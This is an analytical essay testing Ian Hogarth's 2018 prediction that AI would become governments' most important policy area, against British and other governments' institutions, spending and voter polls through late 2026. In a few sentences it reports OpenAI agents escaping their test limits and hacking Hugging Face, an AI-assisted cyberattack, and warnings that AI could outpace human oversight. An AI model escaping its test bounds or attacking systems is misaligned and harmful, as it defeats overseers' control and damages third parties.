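# Ian Hogarth's 2018 prediction that AI would become governments' most important policy area

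## What Hogarth predicted in 2018 and how the prediction can be tested

Ian Hogarth is a British investor and entrepreneur. He specialised in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules) as an engineering student at Cambridge, and later co-founded Songkick, a service for concert-goers. He had invested in more than 30 startups by mid-2018, according to *State of AI* (2018), a survey of the field that he wrote with another investor, Nathan Benaich. He was also an early backer of Anthropic, now one of the leading AI companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

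Hogarth published his essay *AI Nationalism* on 13 June 2018, after giving versions of it as a talk to researchers, investors and politicians over nine months. It argues that continued rapid progress in machine learning will produce a new kind of geopolitics, in which states compete over AI by funding, protecting and restricting companies and talent. Hogarth calls this AI nationalism. The opening summary also makes a much bolder claim, that "AI policy will become the single most important area of government policy." The essay never repeats this claim and its body defends the wider thesis, so readers have to piece together the case for AI outranking every other policy area. Hogarth took charge of the British government's AI taskforce on 12 June 2023, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*.

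### From machine learning to an arms race

Hogarth's argument starts with advances in AI. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat a world champion at the board game Go after training on 30 million human moves. Eighteen months later its successor, AlphaZero, learned only by playing against itself, yet it surpassed AlphaGo and also beat the best chess and shogi programs. Hogarth thought this was still very far from artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the full range of human mental ability), but that it might be a small step towards it.

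Hogarth expected that progress of this sort, if it continued, would unsettle states in three ways. First, machine learning would create vast new businesses and destroy millions of jobs, with the damage falling unevenly across countries. Carmaking was over 10% of Germany's economy and 4% of Britain's, so self-driving cars would harm Germany more. Second, AI would change warfare through cyberattack, cyberdefence and weapons that act partly or wholly on their own. Third, it would speed up science in general, which he thought might be the most profound change of all. For example, a lead in AI might let a state build the first viable fusion reactor. In the extreme, each of these changes could give one country supremacy over the rest, and Hogarth claimed that no government could remain passive while that was possible.

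Hogarth expected an arms race to follow. He used the phrase mostly figuratively, for a contest in which the value of what a country has depends on its lead over others. The race would reinforce itself, because states that spend more to get ahead also speed up the technology that frightened them. It would also change how states treat companies. Hogarth counted seven firms that dominated commercial AI (Google, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu), all of them American or Chinese. He called a company that leads the world market a domestic champion of the country where it has its headquarters. The United States and China would want to keep their champions strong, so much so that he expected the United States not to take antitrust action against Google or Amazon. Other countries faced the prospect of becoming economic dependents of whichever power supplied their software, as Kai-Fu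 Lee, a former head of Google China, had described. That gave countries without champions a motive to protect their own promising companies.

This explains reasonably well why governments would do more about AI, but not why AI would become their most important policy area. Hogarth comes closest to explaining that when he calls AI "omni-use", meaning that it could affect almost every area of national policy, as human intelligence already does. He took the term from Jack Clark, then policy director at the AI company OpenAI.

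Hogarth supported this with two historical parallels, nuclear technology and oil. Both had civilian and military uses, and governments fairly quickly became the main actors in both and stayed so. He pointed to America's 6,800 nuclear warheads and the 695 million barrels in its strategic oil reserve. The American government at first ignored the physicists who were warning it, but the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, then went from no staff in 1941 to more than 100,000 within three years.

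The parallels with nuclear and oil policy do not fully support the prediction that AI would become governments' most important policy area. They show that a state can act late and then on an enormous scale. But outside wartime and a few crises, neither policy area has remained more important than the economy, health or defence as a whole. Hogarth also acknowledged that AI was different because private companies were ahead of every state in expertise and money.

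Hogarth acknowledged that acting on AI uses up leaders' political capital, and that leaders absorbed by another source of instability, such as climate change or Brexit, will find it harder to attend to AI. His example was Britain in 2018. He gave this limit little space, but it is important because a government has only one top priority at a time. A war or a financial crisis can take that place even if everything he wrote about jobs, weapons and science turns out to be right.

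### Nine policies, with nationalisation at the end

Hogarth listed nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI, in rough order of how common each had been over the previous decade, the most common first:

1. Fund machine-learning research and academic institutions.
2. Shape standards and regulation to suit the country's own concerns and companies.
3. Subsidise venture capital, and so invest in the sector indirectly.
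4. Invest directly in key companies.
5. Become a key customer of domestic champions, as Chinese local and national government did with the AI company SenseTime.
6. Block foreign companies from buying domestic AI companies.
7. Block foreign investors from putting money into them.
8. Block partnerships between them and foreign companies.
9. Nationalise key domestic AI companies.

Hogarth forecast "a lot more activity at the bottom of the list", meaning that the rare measures would become common within a few years. He did not say where the bottom begins. In his one example, which concerns item six, political leaders would start to ask whether they should block, or even reverse, takeovers of important AI startups, such as Google's purchase of DeepMind. He listed nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership and control of a company, as an option but did not say how likely it was. The forecast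 could therefore come true without a single nationalisation, so the lack of one should not count against him.

The forecast was also fairly safe, because it extended a trend that had already begun. According to Hogarth's own chronology, France had announced in January 2018 that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval, and in March the United States had blocked a takeover of the chipmaker Qualcomm.

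### What he expected and what he wanted

Hogarth did not approve of the nationalism he predicted. He called it "a dangerous path" and quoted George Orwell's distinction between patriotism, which is defensive, and nationalism, which seeks power over others. He hoped AI would eventually become a global public good, like GPS or the basic protocols of the internet, controlled by a non-profit body that he pictured as a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations.

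He thought it naive to expect that soon. In the meantime, he wanted smaller countries to adopt a milder "AI Patriotism". In particular, he wanted the British government to invest in the country's AI companies and protect them, so that Britain would have a credible say when the global questions came up. He believed Britain and the world would be better off with DeepMind independent.

Hogarth was therefore also lobbying politicians who could bring about part of what he forecast. He had a financial interest as well. He and Benaich declared that between them, personally or through funds, they had invested in or advised a number of the companies in their survey, including Alphabet, Nvidia and Baidu. A later British decision to protect AI companies would thus be weaker evidence of his foresight than the same decision in a country where nobody had read his work, though none of this makes the prediction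 wrong.

The essay found readers quickly. The investor Matt Clifford called it "superb" in his newsletter, *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, though he was not a neutral judge, since Hogarth thanks him in the essay for his feedback. Clifford thought that the Labour party under Jeremy Corbyn might be more open to nationalising an AI company than Hogarth allowed. He also pointed out that Hogarth's model, the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, had failed. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted a passage in *Will AI blur the difference between private and public sectors?* without assessing it. The Next Web's *Expert predicts ‘AI nationalism’ will change geopolitical landscape* (2018) did quote the sentence about the most important area of policy, then moved on to the danger of an American and Chinese duopoly.

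The most searching response came from the founder of the company Witology, in the Russian International Affairs Council's *AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead*. By "AI nationalization" he meant governments and companies pooling their resources for the state's ends, not state ownership. He reported that the term "AI nationalism" had caught on immediately, but argued that the military and economic hopes behind it were largely hypothetical, extrapolated from current progress. He thought the race would go on regardless, since an arms race soon stops depending on how good the technology is. If he was right, governments could make AI a top priority on the strength of expectations alone. The following April, Spence (2019) judged in *The birth of AI nationalism* that Hogarth's prediction "does not appear to be an exaggeration", but was referring to states competing for supremacy in AI,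 not to AI policy outranking all other policy.

### Five ways to read "most important"

None of these readers asked how anyone would know whether Hogarth's prediction that AI would become governments' most important policy area had come true. He gave no date for it, named no countries, and offered no measure of importance. His phrase "over the next few years" applies to the forecast about the list of nine policies. His only condition was that machine learning keep progressing rapidly, which it plainly has.

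Sixteen days later, Benaich and Hogarth published eight forecasts that were more specific. One was that within twelve months the government of a country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, would block an American or Chinese technology company from buying a leading machine-learning company worth more than $100 million. This forecast could be tested because it named an actor, an event, a threshold and a deadline. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, which keeps the running scorecard, lists the result as "Did not happen." Of the eight forecasts from 2018, three were hits, one was a partial hit and four were misses.

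Another of the pair's missed predictions was that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. It had not by 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls, so the prediction was roughly right but too early. Hogarth's claim about AI policy can never be shown to have the date wrong, because a defender can always answer "not yet". The team behind the State of AI Report holds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". By that standard, Hogarth's claim is not a forecast until somebody supplies the missing parts, including a date.

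The prediction can be tested as of early December 2026, eight and a half years after Hogarth made it, which is a generous timeframe for a political prediction. The test can cover the countries he discussed, especially the United States, China and Britain. There are five reasonable ways to measure whether AI has become their governments' most important policy area.

| Reading of "most important" | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
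|---|---|---|
| Leaders' stated priority | Heads of government put AI first in their main speeches and programmes, year after year | AI is one priority among several, or a means to growth or defence |
| The organisation of government | AI has a ministry or central office with the standing of a finance or defence ministry | AI units stay small, or sit inside departments for science or trade |
| Public money | Spending on AI approaches the largest items in the budget | Spending on AI stays far below defence, health or pensions |
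| Voters' ranking | AI leads when pollsters ask people to name the most important issue | Few people name AI unprompted, however worried they are when asked about it |
| Consequences, noticed or not | Decisions about AI shape prosperity, security and science more than any other decisions | AI's effects stay modest, or government policy does little to change them |

Some of these tests are better than others. Leaders' statements are the easiest evidence to find and the easiest to produce. An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, treats growing "arms race" rhetoric as the main form of AI nationalism. If that is correct, speeches will make AI look more important than budgets and ministries do. Spending tends to understate AI's importance, because a ban on chip exports or a licensing law for AI models can matter a great deal and cost the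 government almost nothing, and private companies pay for most AI development anyway. Hogarth's argument hardly mentions voters, and testing their priorities is not much use for China, but in a democracy a subject is unlikely to stay at the top of the government's agenda for long if few voters consider it their top priority.

Judging importance by consequences comes closest to Hogarth's reasons, but it is also the hardest reading to test. Someone who expects AI to transform everything can keep believing the prediction whatever governments say or spend, and it may take decades to find out whether they are right. Large consequences alone would not vindicate the essay either. One step in Hogarth's argument is "forcing governments to act", so if AI mattered more than anything else and governments carried on as before, that would count against him.

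All five readings depend on what counts as AI policy. If AI touches every area of policy, almost any measure could qualify, including a power station that will supply a data centre, a drone programme or a tariff on chips. The prediction would be nearly impossible to disprove if all of these counted, and nearly impossible to confirm if only laws with "artificial intelligence" in the title did. The fairest rule is to count a measure when AI is the main reason the government gives for it, which includes export controls on AI chips and excludes most of the defence budget.

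## What governments have said and built

Britain seems to be good evidence for Hogarth's prediction, judging by what its leaders say and how it organises its government. It has a state laboratory that tests AI models, a minister for AI who attends cabinet and, since 30 November 2026, a cabinet committee on AI that the prime minister chairs. However, this evidence is compromised because Hogarth built part of that government structure.

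### From taskforce to institute

In spring 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI models, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many uses. Hogarth took the chair in June and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government promised the unit the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Its job was to research the risks of AI and help develop international safety standards.

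The unit started with almost no specialists. By September 2023 it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In his first progress report, that month, Hogarth wrote that the taskforce's researchers had 50 years of experience between them. By the end of October they had 150. The following February, Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that the unit had 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. He had also hired two research directors, Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield.

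Hogarth had invested in companies that the Taskforce would examine. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, four of his holdings fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three and his stake in the AI firm Faculty, which the department had not counted as a conflict. The sales used June 2023 prices, so Hogarth, an early backer of Anthropic, gained nothing from any later rise. He arranged to take no personal profit from Stability AI and agreed to stay out of procurement decisions where he had an interest. He remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm.

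The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to *Nate Burnikell*, the government's biography of one of its officials. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration there that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Leading AI companies also agreed to let governments test new models before release, and the institute's work has depended on their goodwill ever since.

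In February 2025 the Labour government that succeeded Sunak's renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on the use of AI for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to SC Magazine UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security*. This was partly a change of emphasis. In a letter about the institute's work, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology insisted on looking beyond today's security risks, and cited an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

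By June 2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. That makes it a serious research laboratory, but it is much smaller than a ministry.

Hogarth's chairmanship of the AI Security Institute has most likely lapsed with no successor announced, though a quiet extension is possible. The last term that the department listed for him ended on 9 December 2025, and Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, a directory of public appointments, lists the post, which took ten days a year, among those that have ended. The institute's website still named him as chair in June 2026, but the site is unreliable, since at the end of November it still placed the institute inside the science department, which no longer existed. In September the government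 made Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, its vice-chair, but the announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), does not mention a chair. Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser who helped set the institute up, has been its director since August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

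### A minister, a second taskforce and other priorities

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and reorganised all this within days. He abolished the science department and promoted Kanishka Narayan to be minister for AI, with a seat at cabinet meetings. He also created an AI Taskforce under Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* reported that the taskforce would sit in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, and that Vallance would answer directly to Burnham. The government again modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce.

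AI moved closer to the prime minister but did not get its own department. Narayan attends cabinet but is not a full member, and splits the job between the Cabinet Office and the business department, which leaves the post well below the chancellor or the defence secretary. Vallance's taskforce is meant to "transform public services and unlock growth". That counts against Hogarth's prediction, because that aim makes AI a tool for the government's other goals.

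Those other goals came first in July. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, described a prime minister who took office amid strained public services, an "unmanageable cost of living" and low trust in politicians, and whose own philosophy was about regional investment and moving power out of Westminster. They treated AI as one of many areas where he had work to do. Narayan was already warning, in language similar to that of Hogarth's essay, that nations had a narrow window to decide "whether they shape AI or get shaped by it", though such warnings are part of an AI minister's job.

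### 30 November 2026

Four months later, on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the same to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. The day before, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) had set out how the risks were growing in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, and Burnham had them publish it that afternoon.

Its main subject was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's view that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. Burnham read aloud the conclusion, in which the institute's leaders said they were "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current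 course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives one of the letter's examples: OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. An institute that studies AI's dangers has some interest in making them look serious, but officials who only wanted attention would be unlikely to have told the prime minister how uncertain they were.

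Burnham announced several things in response, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists. He would chair a new cabinet committee on AI, covering both its opportunities and its safe management. Britain would put AI at the top of the agenda when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and would seek a "Manchester Compact" with four parts:

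- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute would publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami, and Britain would offer its expertise to other countries. That weekend Burnham had already phoned or met Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. The Budget had also added money for testing AI and for cyber defence.

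Burnham told the committee in an aside that it was "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since July. Burnham was well placed to judge, and the remark is good evidence both that AI's salience rose rapidly and that AI was not the government's leading concern when Burnham took office, eight years after Hogarth's essay.

The promise about the G20 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because hosts choose subjects on which other countries might agree, and many of a government's main concerns are not matters for a summit. Tony Blair put Africa and climate change at the top of the G8 agenda in 2005, though neither was his government's main business. Sunak's five priorities, set out in January 2023, were to halve inflation, grow the economy, reduce debt, cut hospital waiting lists and stop small boats crossing the Channel. AI was not among them, yet ten months later he hosted the first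 global summit on AI safety.

The cabinet committee means more because it commits the prime minister's time and brings departments together at home. But prime ministers chair other committees, and this one is days old. It was created just after a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack. Governments often create committees after incidents like this. For Hogarth's prediction to be right, AI would have to remain the most important policy area after the alarm has passed.

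It is also unclear how far Britain can deliver the compact. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the G20 presidency to pursue it but argues that Britain needs American and Chinese support. The summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026), Barker judged from the prime minister's first four months that the timeline could "shift dramatically".

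### What the institute cannot do

Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. Burnham could only ask, because the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that giving it that power would take legislation.

Labour's 2024 election manifesto pledged binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. More than two years later there is no such law. In November 2026 MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and identified ten gaps. Ministers have no statutory power to obtain models for testing, require incident reports or halt a dangerous release, and the law does not require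 independent checks of companies' safety claims. The MPs wanted developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm, among other measures.

After OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the chair of the science committee wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The one bill in Burnham's announcement of 30 November, on cyber security, would toughen the rules for essential services and extend them to data centres, but it would not give the institute access to any models.

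This is the strongest evidence against ranking AI first in Britain, because governments legislate on their top priorities, especially when they have promised to in a manifesto. A decent defence is that most leading models come from American and Chinese companies beyond the reach of British law, so friendly relations with the laboratories might achieve more than a statute. Those relations worked well for a while. Earlier in 2026 the institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to Cavanaugh and Singer.

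The arrangement broke down in September. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the American government had tested them. The reason an official gave Politico was "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, which it was offering only to some American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the first of two setbacks for the institute that month. The second concerned models that the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

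According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had relented and American developers could again give Britain early access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Although it was short, a foreign government had stopped the main function of Britain's flagship AI body with a request, and Britain had no legal means of restoring it.

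### The American body and the rest

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit and placed it inside the federal standards agency, NIST. It began with much less money than the British institute, receiving up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". CAISI tests models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with companies. It also evaluates foreign AI systems and has instructions to resist what the administration considers burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Britain's institute has no comparable role in defending British companies.

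Other American bodies are involved besides CAISI, which may not be the most powerful of them. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, made the request to withhold models from Britain. In August 2026, the White House also completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

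Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan, many of which had British help. Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link such institutes in an international network so that they can compare methods and run tests together. The network has no authority over any company. Stan reports that Bloomberg calls Britain's institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. If so, none of these institutes has more than £66 million a year, and none comes close to the standing of a finance or defence ministry.

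### Hogarth's influence and change of mind

The Taskforce and the institutes abroad do not independently confirm Hogarth's essay, because he led the Taskforce and the other countries' institutes partly copied the institute it became. Others in his circle also had influence. Matt Clifford, an early admirer of the essay, represented Sunak in preparing the Bletchley summit and later advised the prime minister on AI.

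The events of late 2026 are less open to this objection. By then Hogarth's last listed term had ended, another party was in power, and Burnham was reacting to a cyberattack and to AI that was improving faster than expected. Hogarth still had some influence, since the warning came from the institute he helped to build. The objection applies even less to the American evidence, because nothing suggests that the White House had Hogarth in mind when it claimed the right to see American companies' models first.

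A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that Hogarth's 2018 essay predicted governments would act for fear of falling behind one another, but Britain set up its institute out of fear that AI itself might do catastrophic harm. Hogarth had come to share that fear. In April 2023, two months before taking the job, he published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* in the Financial Times. "God-like AI" was his name for a superintelligent system that learns and develops on its own and can transform the world around it. He now saw the race as mainly between companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, which he thought did not know how to reach their goal safely. He imagined confining such work to an "island", a highly secure facility outside which building God-like AI would be illegal until somebody had proved it safe. He expected the race to continue anyway, and thought it would probably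 take a catastrophe to make governments take the danger seriously.

That is a different theory of why AI would become a higher priority, and it fits what happened under Burnham in November better than the 2018 theory does. The prime minister spoke about losing control of AI and wanted rival powers to sign a common agreement. If AI does become Britain's top priority this way, Hogarth's prediction will have come true, but largely not for the reason he gave in 2018.

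In an early 2026 interview with The Times, Hogarth still argued for backing British companies, a position close to the "AI Patriotism" of his original essay. This fits reasonably well with his newer position, because a country with no important AI companies has little say in how fast others develop the technology. September's dispute was an example of this. Britain had built its institute to guard against dangerous AI, but it lost access to the models because another state put its own security first, behaviour much like what Hogarth described in 2018.

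## National AI plans, public money and voters' priorities

Spending is a better test of how much AI matters to a government than speeches or committees, which cost very little. Hogarth used this test himself in 2018, when much of his timeline of the AI race consisted of national AI plans (governments' published programmes of AI goals, spending and rules) and the sums attached to them.

### The plans of 2018 and their successors

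Hogarth thought China was far ahead of everyone else. In 2017 its government had announced that China would lead the world in AI by 2030, and since 2014 it had been running a fund of 138 billion yuan (then $21.9 billion) to build up the country's chip industry. Other governments' plans were smaller.

| Government | In Hogarth's essay | More recent plan | Public money in the recent plan |
|---|---|---|---|
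| China | Plan of 2017 to lead the world by 2030 | "AI Plus", August 2025 | No overall sum |
| United States | $1.2 billion of unclassified AI research in 2016 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No budget of its own |
| Britain | £600 million "over the coming years", April 2018 | AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | £2 billion, added in June 2025 |
| European Union | €20 billion by 2020, April 2018 | AI gigafactories, February 2025 | Part of about €30 billion |
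| France | €1.5 billion over four years, March 2018 | Investment pledges, February 2025 | Small part of €109 billion |
| South Korea | $2.2 billion, May 2018 | Budget for 2026 | About $7 billion in one year |

The recent plans contain less new public money than advertised. Matt Clifford, the investor who had praised Hogarth's essay in 2018, wrote Britain's plan. It made 50 recommendations but had no budget until the government's Spending Review five months later. In that review, ministers promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. They had cancelled an earlier version of the project the previous August, so some of the apparent increase restored money they had withdrawn.

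The American plan has more than 90 measures, most of which direct federal agencies to remove rules, speed up permits for data centres or promote exports. China's programme is mainly about getting the rest of the economy to use AI, with a target of 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030.

The European Commission first proposed spending €20 billion on gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for AI. By November 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was planning seven for about €30 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua. Private investors are supposed to provide much of this money, and the Commission said at the outset that its own first contribution would come from existing programmes. The €20 billion in Hogarth's timeline was also a target for combined public and private investment.

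South Korea's AI spending is the best evidence here for Hogarth's prediction. President Lee Jae-myung proposed 10.1 trillion won for AI in 2026, about three times as much as the year before. The South Korean plan in Hogarth's timeline was worth $2.2 billion over several years, so annual spending has probably grown more than tenfold. Even so, AI's share of Lee's proposed budget was about 1.4%, and defence was to get more than six times as much.

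Stanford University's AI Index had counted 75 national AI strategies by the end of 2023, and more governments have published them since. This shows that interest in AI is widespread, but not that governments rank it highly, because a plan is little guide to what a government would give up to carry it out. Nearly every country also has a national biodiversity plan, because a UN treaty requires one, and few people would conclude that biodiversity is governments' top priority.

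### The defence budget as a yardstick

Hogarth believed that government spending on AI in 2018 was "tiny compared to the investment we will see". He asked what would happen if Britain spent something closer to its annual defence budget, then £45 billion, instead of about £500 million over several years. He posed this as a question rather than a forecast, so it would be unfair to mark him wrong because Britain never did it. The defence budget is still a useful measure of how much a government spends on a top priority.

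The October 2026 Budget gave the UK government a good opportunity to show that AI had become a priority. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review. Other totals are higher because they cover more. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, counted over £600 million, and Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, counted over £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms together.

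Much of the package is only partly AI policy. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for biosecurity, including £65 million for monitoring diseases and developing medical countermeasures, and £130 million for cyber defence. The rest includes money for the AI Security Institute and for a state fund that invests in British AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting a new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for their models, twice what the government is spending on it.

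The smallest item on the list is the £10 million a year that the Treasury set aside to study how AI will change jobs and industries, and how Britain should prepare. Such a small sum suggests that ministers either didn't share Hogarth's expectation that AI would destroy millions of jobs, or didn't think it would happen soon.

Britain's main spending tables sort spending by department and function and have no line for AI, so any total is an estimate. A generous estimate would add the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the full £750 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer and Koopman's £700 million for the Budget package, making £3.45 billion. This total probably counts some money twice, and it leaves out ordinary research grants and AI spending from departments' own budgets. The money will take several years to spend, but the comparison below treats it as one year's spending.

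| British public spending | Annual amount | £3.45 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, 2026–27 | £68.3 billion | 5% |
| Health, 2025–26 | £216.6 billion | 1.6% |
| Social security benefits, 2026–27 | £352.8 billion | 1% |
| All public spending, 2026–27 | £1,419 billion | 0.2% |

The defence figure comes from Dods Political Intelligence's *The Defence Investment Plan*, and the health figure comes from the Chartered Institute of Housing's table *Departmental Expenditure Limits (DEL) and Total Managed Expenditure (TME)*. The other two figures are plans in the UK government's *Public Expenditure Statistical Analyses 2026*.

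Hogarth was right about the direction. His £500 million was about 1% of a year's defence budget. The equivalent is now roughly seven times as much in cash terms and about 5% of the defence budget, which has itself grown by half. AI funding would still have to grow twentyfold to match defence.

This total leaves out military AI, which Hogarth expected to be important. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan* (June 2026) includes more than £5 billion for autonomous and uncrewed systems, and £7.5 billion for military data networks and digital targeting. Most of this would not count as AI policy under a strict rule, since a drone can be useful with very little AI. Counting all of it would bring the total to about £16 billion, which is still only about a twentieth of the plan's £298 billion defence budget for the same four years.

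New spending is a fairer guide to current priorities than total spending, because large budgets mostly reflect old commitments, such as pensions and nurses' pay, that a government cannot drop when its interests change. AI does badly on this measure too. The Defence Investment Plan added £15 billion to what the forces had already been promised, more than 20 times even Koopman's total for AI. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) gives £2.6 billion to a single round of £100 payments towards household energy bills. It also reports that war in the Middle East had added an average of £14 billion a year to the forecast cost of government debt. Costs like that leave little money for a new priority, even if the government is worried about it.

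### The surge came from companies

Hogarth cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that the largest technology companies had spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016. He thought investment in AI research and commercialisation could rise to between 10 and 100 times its level at the time if governments recognised what was at stake.

Investment did rise that much, but most of the money was private. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. They planned to spend up to $740 billion in total in 2026, according to figures Fortune published that October. The upper figure is 25 to 37 times McKinsey's estimate for 2016.

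This ratio is only a rough guide because the two measures are different. McKinsey estimated spending on AI alone, including research and takeovers. Capital spending covers buildings and equipment of every kind, including Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out researchers' salaries. But if only half of the $740 billion were for AI, that half would still be 12 to 18 times the 2016 figure, within the range Hogarth gave.

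Companies now plan to put sums the size of a defence budget into AI. Meta plans to spend the least of the four companies, at up to $145 billion, which is still well above what Britain spends on its armed forces. Hogarth cited the Manhattan Project, which cost $25 billion in 2016 dollars, as an example of how fast a state can move once it decides to. The four companies' combined plans for 2026 are roughly 20 times that cost, after adjusting for inflation.

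Few governments could now match even one leading AI company's spending on computing without cutting something voters care about. Hogarth's essay assumed they could afford to compete, because in 2018 the leading companies' computing costs ran into the hundreds of millions of dollars, which he considered small next to government budgets. He concluded that countries such as Britain, Germany, Canada and Singapore could in theory compete directly with the United States and China. His parallel with nuclear technology also looks weaker now, because governments have not become the main actors in AI.

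It is hard to argue that AI is a government's top priority when the government neither pays for most of it nor controls it by law. Private spending is a reasonable excuse for small AI budgets, since governments also treat banking as vital without funding the banks. But they regulate banks heavily, while Britain still has no law on the safety of frontier AI.

### What voters name first

The best British evidence on voters' priorities is the Ipsos Issues Index, which the polling company has run every month for over 50 years. Interviewers telephone about 1,000 adults and ask them to name the most important issue facing Britain, then any other important issues. As Ipsos' *Half see immigration as an important issue facing Britain* (2025) explains, the interviewers do not suggest any answers. This matters because people who hear a list tend to agree that most of it is important. Open questions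 like these measure issue salience, meaning how often people name a subject when asked which issues matter most.

Ipsos interviewed 995 adults between 5 and 11 August for its *Issues Index August 2026* (2026). Only 3% mentioned AI or technology as an important issue, and 1% (five people) called it the most important. The topic ranked 20th, just behind public services in general. Immigration came first with 42%, followed by the economy with 32%, inflation with 21% and the health service with 20%.

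Some people worried about AI may have named one of its effects instead, most likely unemployment, which 11% named. Even if everyone in that 11% had been thinking of AI, the combined figure would be at most 14%, a third of the figure for immigration.

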